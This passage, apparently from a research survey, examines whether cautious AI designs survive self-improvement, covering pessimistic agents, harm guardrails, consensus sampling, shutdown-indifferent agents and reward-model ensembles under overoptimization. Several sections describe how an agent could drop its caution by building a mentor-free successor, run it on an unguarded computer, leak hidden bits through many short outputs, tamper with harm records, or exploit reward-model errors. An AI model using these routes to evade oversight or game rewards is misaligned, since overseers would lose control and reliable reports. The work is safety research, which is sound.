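If consumers remember the whole past and γ stays small but positive, only pessimists survive, and they keep the risky asset's price below the value its average dividend would justify. If consumers remember only one period, Bayesians eventually set the price in every period, but the other types need not disappear and the average price is still too low.

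Compounding probably explains the pessimists' success. When the risky asset sells at its fundamental value, it returns no more than the bond on average, but its returns vary. A group that gains 50% in a good period and loses 50% in a bad one ends up with 25% less wealth, although its average return is zero. Eichberger and Guerdjikova note that the shares of the types in their model change much as wealth would if everyone saved at the same fixed rate.

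All the consumers in this model, including the Bayesians, are risk-neutral. Pessimism makes some of them avoid a gamble that risk aversion would also make them avoid. The model does not include an expected-utility maximizer with correct beliefs and logarithmic utility, which Blume and Easley's 1992 result suggests would do very well.

### Wrong models and many models

In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, He and Libgober (2025) study more generally when a wrong model of the world can displace a correct one. In their setting, agents meet in pairs to play a game, and each agent adopts the belief that best fits its data from among those its model allows. He and Libgober give conditions under which a correct model can lose only to a wrong one that allows several beliefs, so that the agent can still draw inferences from its data. Such a wrong model sometimes wins because opponents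 respond to how the agent plays. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020) notes that Blume and Easley's result assumes traders who take prices as given, and who therefore can't gain by influencing others in this way.

He and Libgober's agents can have several beliefs open, but each settles on one before it acts, so this is different from having a credal set. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) describes a single agent that switches models when a rival fits better. Extreme pessimism about the stock market persists more easily than extreme optimism, because pessimists stay out of the market and see little that could correct them, while optimists trade and gradually learn the truth. If the agent can compare any number of models at once, it may abandon even the true one, because some wrong model will happen to fit the data better. An agent that keeps many models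 therefore needs some protection against overfitting.

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) compares Bayesians with no-regret learners, which don't assume a correct model but whose results approach those of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The paper also studies Bayesians who make small mistakes in their priors or updates, and ways to make Bayesian learning more robust to changes in the environment. Low regret doesn't guarantee survival, because if a learner's log wealth trails an informed trader's by only ½ ln t after t periods, its relative wealth shrinks toward zero in proportion to 1/√t.

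A market that selects the single most accurate trader loses the benefit of balancing traders with opposite errors. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* models a market in which some traders consider the market's consensus, and gives conditions under which opposite errors offset each other.

### Traders that could change their own rule

Traders in these market models may learn, but they keep the same preferences and way of choosing. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, point out that selection can work only on behaviour already present in the economy. An agent that can redesign itself could introduce new behaviour or copy a more successful competitor.

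The worst-case trader with a range of 0.2 to 0.8 may not want to copy the informed trader's portfolio, which pays twice as much as its own in A and two thirds as much in B. If the probability of A is 0.2, copying lowers its expected log wealth by about 0.19. Because it ranks portfolios by their worst case, it would keep its rule and go on losing half its relative wealth every five periods. If it knows that the probability of A never changes, it can instead close the gap with the informed trader by learning from the results.

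A trader's share of wealth is also a poor measure of whether it got what it wanted. An expected-utility maximizer that loses share to a more cautious saver has consumed its wealth when it preferred to, so it has no reason to redesign itself. An agent that needs resources for a distant goal would care more about the loss, but it could respond by saving more, whatever its decision rule.

Selection through wealth also takes time. A loss of 0.020 nats a period has little effect over ten large trades but a great deal over ten thousand. Blume and Easley expect wealth to drive the outcome in financial markets, where people trade much faster than they learn from one another, but not in a slow market such as housing in Ithaca, New York. Software that could rewrite itself between trades would be more like the housing market, and its choice of successor could determine whether it stays ambiguity-averse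 before competition had much effect.

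## Proved guarantees for agents that defer when their models disagree

What makes an agent cautious partly determines whether its caution survives its choice of successor. Several researchers have designed systems that hold many models and act conservatively, ask for help or decline to answer when the models disagree, and have proved guarantees for these designs. How such a guarantee applies to self-improvement depends on whether it covers building a successor, whether it requires a true model to be among those the system considers, and whether the successor would be cautious too.

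### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that learns from rewards in an unknown environment. A mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe, can choose actions on its behalf. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates its posterior over world-models, which is the probability it gives each model after everything it has observed.
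2. Starting with the most probable model, it adds models to a group until their combined posterior exceeds a threshold β.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward across the group is highest.
4. It decides whether to follow that policy or let the mentor act. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors and calculates what the mentor would earn. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value plus a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

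The group serves as a credal set, and the third step is the worst-case rule. But the agent also assigns a probability to every model in the group, so it could average the models and maximize expected utility without learning anything new. Its imprecision therefore comes entirely from how it chooses.

The threshold limits the agent's pessimism. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 finding by Gaskett that preparing for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

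### Building a successor when β is 0.85

Suppose β is 0.85, and the agent can either build a successor or carry on as it is. Its three models, Safe, Harmful and Neutral, have posteriors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Building is worth 10 under Safe and −20 under Harmful. Carrying on is worth 2 under Safe and 1 under Harmful. Both options are worth 0 under Neutral. Cohen and Hutter's rewards run from 0 to 1, but adding 20 to these values and dividing by 30 fits them to that scale without changing the agent's preferences.

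Safe's posterior is below 0.85, so the agent adds Harmful to the group, for a total of 0.9. Building is worth −20 at worst and carrying on is worth 1, so the agent carries on. It then observes something six times as likely under Safe as under the other two models. This raises Safe's posterior to 0.9, which is enough for Safe to form the group alone, so the agent builds the successor even though its design hasn't changed.

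A precise agent that averaged the three models would start building sooner:

| Posteriors of Safe, Harmful and Neutral | Group | Pessimistic agent | Average value of building | Average value of carrying on | Precise agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Safe and Harmful | Carries on | 0 | 1.5 | Carries on |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | Safe and Harmful | Carries on | 5 | 1.75 | Builds |
| 0.9, 0.075, 0.025 | Safe | Builds | 7.5 | 1.875 | Builds |

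But the precise agent is sometimes the more cautious one. Once Harmful leaves the group, the pessimistic agent ignores it, while the precise agent still gives it a weight of 0.075. If building were worth −200 under Harmful, the average value of building in the last row would be −6. The precise agent would then carry on, while the pessimistic agent would build.

Caution is right to end this way if the evidence bears on what successors do, for example if the agent has watched people test small successors in isolation and seen them behave as Safe predicted. But evidence unrelated to successors can also end caution, which is dangerous. For example, if Harmful is worse than Safe at forecasting delivery times, its posterior falls with every delivery it gets wrong.

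If Safe and Harmful disagree only about successors, ordinary experience gives no evidence for one over the other. Safe remains exactly twice as probable as Harmful, so its posterior never exceeds 2/3 and the agent stays cautious however much it learns. Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem relies on pairs of models like this.

### What the pessimistic agent is proved to do

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's world-models include the true environment, that its models of the mentor include the mentor's actual policy, and that its rewards never fall below some positive amount. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least about as well as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero.

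Neither result establishes how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter explain that the usual bounds on total losses are impossible in general environments, because an environment may contain traps the agent can never leave.

The successor example shows how deferring can stop. If the values are on the 0-to-1 scale, the random amount is uniformly distributed from 0 to 2, and the agent is sure that the mentor would build, then the agent defers 9% of the time while Harmful is in the group. Once Safe is alone in the group, the agent is ready to build and expects to do as well as the mentor could, so it never defers.

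The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. By setting β close enough to 1, the designers can make the agent as unlikely as they like to be the first to cause any given event of this kind. They don't have to describe the event or be able to recognize it.

The proof pairs the true model with a disaster model, which makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Observations before the event therefore leave the ratio of the disaster model's posterior to the true model's at its initial value, c. If β is high enough, the disaster model is always in the group, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will prefer any policy with a positive worst-case value. If there is none, it defers to the mentor.

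The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, β must be at least 0.99999 to keep this probability to 1%. With β at 0.85, the formula gives 150, which is no guarantee at all. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a while at the start could make w much larger in practice. That would not change c, which may be tiny for an event that is complicated to describe.

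The theorem also requires the agent's models to include every world-model that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory, and a computer must be able to detect the event within similar limits. Nobody can run the agent with so many models. Cohen and Hutter present it as an ideal that practical designs might approximate.

Building a successor for the first time is such an event if a program can detect it within those limits, so the theorem covers it. An agent with a high enough β would then probably never build a successor on its own initiative. But the mentor may build one on the agent's behalf. After that, building another successor is no longer unprecedented, although building a new kind might be.

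Gradual changes are harder to rule out. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, choosing heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more often than tails, so an observer eventually becomes 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin. If the mentor had made every choice, the observer would probably never have reached that conclusion. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the choice that finally convinces the observer can be one of the mentor's. Similarly, an agent could bring about most of a change in its own design and leave the last step to the mentor.

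The proofs also show that the models in the agent's group eventually match the true environment in predicting the results of the actions it takes. In familiar situations, the agent will therefore behave much like a precise expected-utility maximizer with correct beliefs. The models may continue to disagree about actions it never takes, so with a high β, it stays cautious longest about actions like building a successor.

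### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) put the caution in a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an action if its probability of harm could be too high. They compare the problem to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which one. A majority vote fails if that person is outvoted. Acting on the highest estimate of harm is safe, but it counts implausible theories as much as plausible ones. The guardrail therefore searches for a theory that is both cautious and plausible.

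If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then uses the theory with the highest product. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, the chosen theory never underestimates the true probability of harm. They don't establish how many observations are enough.

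An agent's observations are rarely independent, because they depend on what it has already done. For this case, the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the probability of harm.

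To compare these rules with simple averaging, suppose the probability that building a successor causes harm is 0.01 under Safe, 0.4 under Harmful and 0.1 under Neutral. Let the guardrail block any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds 0.1, and let α be 0.05.

| Posteriors of Safe, Harmful and Neutral | Average | Highest product | Highest among theories kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
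| 0.9, 0.075, 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

After the new evidence, a guardrail that averages would allow the agent to build, but both of the cautious rules would still block it. Even so, an α of 0.05 guarantees little, because if the true theory had a prior of 0.1, there could be up to a 50% chance that the guardrail underestimates the harm. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an α below 0.001, so the guardrail would keep many more theories and block many more actions.

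Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten possible actions, where any reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over its models, so the extra caution had no clear advantage in this game, although its guarantee holds however the observations are generated.

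Like the pessimistic agent, the guardrail needs the true theory to be among those it considers. When the observations are independent and the true theory is missing, the posterior settles on the theories that fit the data best, but these could be wrong about harm. Bengio and colleagues hope to find bounds that work with partial theories, so that no single theory has to describe everything correctly. They also worry that the agent proposing actions might learn to exploit errors in the guardrail's estimates, which experiments with ensembles of models can test directly.

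The records of harm might be unreliable too. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. The two make the same predictions as long as the records are correct, so no amount of data from that period is enough to distinguish them. With α low enough, the guardrail will probably keep both theories until the agent tampers with the records, after which the new data will favour the theory about records. If the theory about actual harm also treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

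The same guardrail can stop an agent from building a successor if the guardrail's definition of harm includes what the successor later does. But it would have to estimate the behaviour of a system that doesn't exist yet, and its data might contain nothing similar.

In 2025, Bengio and other researchers proposed using a system called Scientist AI as such a guardrail. It would develop theories to explain data and answer questions about them, with explicit estimates of its uncertainty, but would have no goals of its own. Omohundro's argument applies less directly to a system like this because it wouldn't choose its successor to get something it wants, though the agent behind the guardrail still might.

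### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method for combining several generative models without knowing which are trustworthy. None has to be true, but some have to be safe, meaning they rarely produce harmful outputs. The method is meant for harm that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in an image or a security flaw planted in a program.

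Suppose there are k models and the designers want the result to be nearly as safe as the safest s of them. The algorithm repeats these steps up to R times:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it generate an output.
2. Find the probability that each model gives to that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities, divided by the average of all k.

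The algorithm abstains if it rejects R outputs in a row. If three models gave an output probabilities of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08, then with s = 2 the algorithm would accept it about 94% of the time. If one model had planted something in the output, the probabilities might be 0.30, 0.001 and 0.001, and the algorithm would accept it about 1% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues prove that their algorithm's probability of returning an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. If each of those models produces an unsafe output one time in a million and R is 10, the algorithm does so at most one time in 100,000. The bound holds for any definition of "unsafe", and the algorithm doesn't need to be given one.

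The algorithm is useful only if it doesn't abstain too often, which requires a majority of the models to be safe and to give similar probabilities to many of the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues measure this overlap by taking the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output and adding these up. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9ᴿ, or about 35% for R = 10 and 12% for R = 20.

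Kalai and colleagues tried the algorithm on 30 image prompts, with two ordinary sources and one that hid a made-up credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never did. It abstained on 37% of the prompts when R was 1 and on none when R was 4. They describe the test as a sanity check, and it was easy because the hidden-message source gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image a probability of 0.

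Long outputs are a problem because even two harmless language models may have a tiny overlap on them. There are many ways to write a long text, and the two models give most of them slightly different probabilities. If the output were the complete code of a successor, the algorithm would probably abstain, which would be safe but would also stop the models from building a good successor.

The guarantee covers only one output at a time, but an agent could instead build a successor through thousands of short outputs. Kalai and colleagues show that untrustworthy models can pass at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information through a single response, which is 2 bits when R is 3. Over 10,000 responses, this could reach 20,000 bits, enough for a short program. Kalai and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to agents that act over many steps.

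The guarantee also depends on how different the models are. If a developer replaced all three models with copies of one improved model, the copies would always agree, so the algorithm would accept every output and be no safer than that model alone. Kalai and colleagues suggest training models to overlap more so that the algorithm abstains less often, but doing this carelessly could give the models the same flaw.

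### Uncertainty about what people want

The models in these designs disagree about the world or about which outputs to produce. An assistant can also be uncertain about what the person it helps wants. Benavoli and colleagues study this uncertainty in a game where a robot can carry out a new plan, do nothing, or propose the plan to a person, who may approve it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, which it has to learn from the person's choices.

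Suppose the robot is certain that its plan is worth 10, compared with 0 for doing nothing, and the person judges plans correctly 90% of the time. Proposing the plan is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, so the robot carries it out without asking. Now suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20. Carrying it out is worth −5 on average, while proposing it is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 3.5, so the robot proposes it.

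Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will defer only if it is uncertain about the person's utility function. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 imperfect choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

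A robot with one probability function over possible utility functions can defer in this way, so this kind of uncertainty doesn't require a credal set. Becoming precise would therefore not remove the robot's reason to defer, but learning could, because the robot has less to gain from asking as it becomes more certain of what the person wants. If asking also has a downside, a robot that is certain will never ask, even if the person never makes mistakes.

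The incomplete preferences that Benavoli and colleagues consider necessary are the person's. They conclude that the robot should represent several utility functions, so that when the person is forced to choose between plans they can't compare, it doesn't mistake the choice for an error. A self-improving robot would have a reason to keep all of these functions as long as it wanted to serve the person, because combining them into one would misrepresent what the person wants.

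They propose that an instruction to shut down should outrank any amount of success at the robot's task. This priority violates continuity, because no chance of finishing the task, however high, would justify even a tiny risk of disobeying. Bales found no argument that violating continuity makes an agent exploitable, so a self-improving agent would have less reason to remove this priority than to remove cyclic preferences.

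### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley proposed another design, in which the agent's own preferences are incomplete. The agent has preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, so it would have no preference for running longer and less reason to resist shutdown. The design doesn't involve a credal set, so the agent could have precise credences and still be unable to rank a long future against a short one. But the design does need the agent's preferences to stay incomplete, because an agent that completed them as it improved itself might come to prefer the longer futures.

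Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button to keep running longer. The trained agents pressed the button about half the time, however much they could gain from it. Thorstad objects that an agent that does this can miss the chance to collect many more coins in a longer run. By Omohundro's reasoning, the agent's designers have a reason to complete its preferences, even if the agent itself has no reason to.

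Thorstad also questions the theorems that motivate such designs. Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem supports fears of catastrophe only with further assumptions about how agents respond to shutdown requests. Thorstad also considers it implausible to assume, as a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar does, that training is equally likely to produce any reward function consistent with it.

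### What a successor would keep

None of these proofs guarantees that a successor will be cautious. Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent follows the same rule at every step and can't rewrite it. If the agent builds a successor, the successor is part of its environment, and the theorem doesn't limit what the successor does. To have the same guarantee, the successor would need the same rule, a β close enough to 1, a mentor, and a set of models that includes the true one.

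Whether the agent would choose such a successor depends on which models are in its group at the time. Suppose it can build either a full successor, which has all three models, the worst-case rule and access to the mentor, or a lean one, which keeps only Safe.

| Option | Value according to Safe | Value according to Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Build the full successor | 9.5 | 5 |
| Build the lean successor | 10 | −20 |
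| Carry on | 2 | 1 |

While Safe and Harmful are both in the group, the agent builds the full successor, which is worth at least 5. Once only Safe remains, the agent builds the lean successor because this avoids the loss of 0.5 from running the other models and consulting the mentor.

If the original agent later saw evidence that reduced Safe's posterior to 0.8, Harmful could return to the group and the agent would become cautious again. The lean successor has no other model to bring back, so it permanently loses its caution on evidence that would have suspended the original agent's caution only temporarily.

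A higher β would help, because building the first successor that has no mentor is an unprecedented event. An agent with a high enough β would probably not build it unless the mentor chose that action. The mentor would then have to judge whether the successor was cautious enough, perhaps without understanding its code.

The harm guardrail and the consensus sampler run outside the models they check, so a successor doesn't need to inherit them if people apply them to it too. But an agent could avoid both by starting its successor on a computer that doesn't use them. To prevent this, the guardrail would have to classify that one action as harmful before the successor had done anything wrong.

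## Experiments on model ensembles under optimization pressure

Bengio and colleagues worried that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the guardrail that checks its actions. Language-model developers already face a version of this problem, because they train models to get high scores from other models, and those scores are sometimes wrong. Several teams have measured how much an ensemble helps, meaning a group of scoring models whose scores can differ.

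### How the experiments work

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual training method. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, and an answer that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its answers score higher. They usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting version, because a policy that drifts too far may produce answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

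Training against an imperfect reward model often improves the answers at first and then makes them worse, even though their scores keep rising. Researchers call this overoptimization. To detect it, they need a measure of quality that isn't used in training.

With an ensemble, each answer gets several scores, and the experimenter has to combine them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways of doing this:

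- Take the mean of the scores.
- Take the lowest score.
- Take the mean and subtract a multiple of the variance.

Suppose three reward models score one answer at 9, 9 and 0, and all three score another answer at 5. The first answer has the higher mean, 6 to 5, but the second has the higher minimum, 5 to 0. The second also ranks higher if half the variance is subtracted from the mean, because the first answer's variance of 18 lowers its score to −3, while the second answer has no variance and stays at 5.

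A precise agent that gave each reward model an equal probability of being right would maximize the mean score. The worst-case rule picks the answer with the highest minimum score. But training a policy on the minimum for each answer is harsher than applying the worst-case rule to the whole policy. If one reward model scores a policy's two answers at 1 and 0 and another scores them at 0 and 1, both models give the policy an average of 0.5, but taking the minimum for each answer gives it 0.

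Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three methods are closely related. They combine the scores r with the formula

−c × ln(average of e^(−r/c)),

where a smaller c means more caution. The result approaches the mean as c grows and the minimum as c shrinks to zero. Subtracting the variance divided by 2c approximates the formula and matches it exactly if the scores follow a normal distribution. The approximation can be poor for a small ensemble. With c at 1, the formula gives the scores of 9, 9 and 0 a combined value of about 1.1, whereas the variance penalty gives −3, which is lower than any of the three scores.

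An agent that ranks answers by this formula also maximizes the expected value of −e^(−r/c), with equal probabilities for the reward models, so it is a precise, risk-averse expected-utility maximizer. An agent could therefore replace the worst-case rule with a single probability function and still avoid answers that its models disagree about, if it stayed risk-averse enough.

### What ensembles prevent

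Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as their standard of true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the larger one. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

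The first experiments used best-of-n selection, in which the policy generates n answers and the ensemble picks one. With n as high as 12,500, selecting by the minimum or the variance-penalized mean of the ensemble's scores never led to overoptimization, but selecting by the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. All three methods beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

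Overoptimization was harder to prevent when training the policy. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers. With noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble's scores grew about 2.5 times over training when the policy maximized the mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. Maximizing the mean therefore moves the policy towards answers the models disagree about, unless something discourages this.

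The small reward models learned from the same large model that later judged the results. This favours ensembles in one respect, because the experiment leaves out any error the large model makes about what people want. The reward models also stayed fixed while the policy changed.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used preferences from human raters and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines a model's starting values and the sample of text it sees. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate news summaries. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

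On data like their training data, the 25 models had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers in the first two tasks, they chose different answers more than half the time. Testing accuracy only on familiar data could therefore miss differences between the models.

The researchers compared ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When they selected summaries of Reddit posts by mean score, the selected summaries beat the starting policy's 90% of the time with the separately pretrained ensembles, 87.3% with the ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% with an average single model. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons. Such a judge can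 miss errors it shares with the reward models being tested, so the researchers also used a language model that had not seen the data as a judge. Its judgments also favoured ensembles but showed more overoptimization in the trained policies.

Some errors remained in every ensemble because all its members shared them. The researchers identified five that the trained policies exploited. Lists made up about 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data, but about half of the policy's answers after training against an ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original text. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to be wrong.

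Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement among ensemble members measures uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but not far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way. Optimization moves the policy into those distant regions. An agent that uses disagreement to decide when to be cautious could therefore become less cautious as it searches harder, without any change to its decision rule.

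A developer who kept the best-performing agents would have a reason to keep ensembles, because they usually beat a single reward model. But the developer would have no consistent reason to use the ensemble's minimum (the worst-case rule) rather than its mean. The mean usually did as well as the more cautious methods or better, and the minimum did worse overall, although the cautious methods did better in Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels.

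### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why no method of combining scores can solve this by itself. They call the scoring models judges and treat each score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Suppose three judges score an answer at 7, 8 and 9. Its true quality might be 8, with errors of −1, 0 and 1, or it might be 3, with errors of 4, 5 and 6. The scores are the same in both cases, so nothing computed from them alone, including the judges' disagreement, can distinguish the two. Detecting the shared error of 5 requires outside information about quality or an assumption about how the errors arise.

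Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between judges. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean's error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

For ten judges with a correlation of 0.6, this is 0.1 + 0.54, or 64% of a single judge's error variance. With no correlation, it would be 10%. Adding more judges to the correlated group cannot reduce it below 60%.

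Search makes the remaining error more serious, because picking the highest score favours answers that the judges overrate. If the errors are no more prone to extreme values than a normal distribution with the same variance v, and the judges have no constant bias, the expected overstatement of the best of K answers is at most

√(2v ln K).

The table applies this formula to a choice among 1,000 answers. Overstatement is in standard deviations of one judge's error. Disagreement is the expected variance of the judges' scores for a single answer, in units of σ².

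| Judges | Correlation of errors | Error variance left in the mean | Disagreement | Largest expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 100% | 0 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 64% | 0.36 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 91% | 0.09 | 3.5 |

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore only slightly safer than one. The judges who disagree most are the safest to average because their errors cancel out. An agent that acted when disagreement was low would place the most trust in the group with the highest correlation, although that group has the least reliable mean of the three groups of ten.

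The last column gives upper bounds on the overstatement, which is usually smaller because a high score partly reflects high quality. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, where true quality varied as much as one judge's error and K went up to 32, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound.

The correlation among real judges can be high. Afrin and Shihab tested a panel of four judges from three model families on answers from two small language models, and found it equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. When selecting the best of 32 answers, a single judge overstated the quality of its choice by 1.19 standardized units for one language model and 1.27 for the other. The panel reduced these errors to 0.80 and 0.69. The selected answers improved less, with their shortfall from the best available answer going from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Afrin and Shihab measured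 quality with another learned model, whose own random errors can't be distinguished from errors shared by the whole panel.

Afrin and Shihab avoided that problem in a second test by using GSM8K, a set of school math problems with known answers. Five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 problems. Choosing by their mean score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time and choosing by their minimum score 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. None of the more elaborate methods clearly beat the mean either. The language model solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test could easily have missed a real difference between the methods.

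Disagreement within an ensemble can still predict its error well in some settings. *POETS* (2026) reports a nearly perfect correlation between an ensemble's variance and its squared error on molecule-design benchmarks. This doesn't contradict Afrin and Shihab, who show only that the scores can't establish such a correlation by themselves. Establishing it requires measuring the errors against the benchmark's own results, and the correlation may not hold once optimization moves a policy toward answers that the whole ensemble scores incorrectly.

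### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) try to detect unreliable scores without using disagreement between models. They use a single reward model and train a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. When the small network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike those it was trained on, so the method subtracts the prediction error from the answer's score. It can penalize an answer that a whole ensemble would overrate, as long as the answer is unusual.

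The researchers used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to generate up to 512 candidate answers per problem. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K problems but also tested it on MATH-500, a harder set of math problems, and BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of candidates and at 512.

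| Task | Selection by | Best accuracy | Accuracy with 512 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| | Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| | Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| | Reward model with penalty | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| | Penalty alone | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward model | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| | Reward model with penalty | 18.5 | 11.0 |
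| | Penalty alone | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the damage from searching too hard, and on the other tasks it prevented some. On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer gave better results. This suggests that the penalty works largely by keeping the choice close to what the language model normally produces. That helps when the reward model is unreliable, but it could also exclude an unusual answer that is better than the typical ones.

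Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. The main experiments used one small language model and one main reward model, and neither changed during the search.

Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's representations more accurately but were worse at detecting unusual answers, because they predicted those well too. With 512 candidates, selection with the two larger predictors was right 78.4% and 80.2% of the time, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the smaller ones. A self-improving agent that upgraded its predictor to reduce prediction error could accidentally make itself less cautious.

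### Being conservative first and optimizing later

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which more conservative training was followed by more reward hacking, by which they mean exploiting errors in the reward models. They trained the language model Qwen3-14B in two stages. The first used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. One DPO setting controls how closely the model stays to its starting version, and they compared values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. In the second stage, they trained each resulting model online, on its own new answers to GSM8K problems, to maximize the mean score of three smaller reward models.

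They measured damage by comparing the reward models' score with the policy's accuracy, each relative to its value at the start of online training. Whenever the relative score exceeded the relative accuracy, they added the difference to a running total. The total rose with the conservatism of the first stage, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. They attribute this to conservative training making a policy's answers less varied, which leaves online training with fewer ways to improve without exploiting the reward models.

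The evidence for this is weak. Three unrelated totals would come out in that order one time in six, and the paper doesn't report how much the totals vary between repeated runs. The total also ignores negative values, yet the difference between relative score and relative accuracy was negative for most of training, the opposite of what reward hacking would produce. In the least conservative run, the difference fell to about minus 3 million, which suggests that one of the starting values was close to zero and made the ratio meaningless.

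The paper's explanation is that a more conservative setting makes the policy's answers less varied, but its proof shows the opposite. The measured variety was almost the same for all three policies after the first stage. The conservatism setting also controlled a penalty in the second stage, so the experiment doesn't isolate the first stage's effect. Sahoo and colleagues call for tests with more settings and other models.

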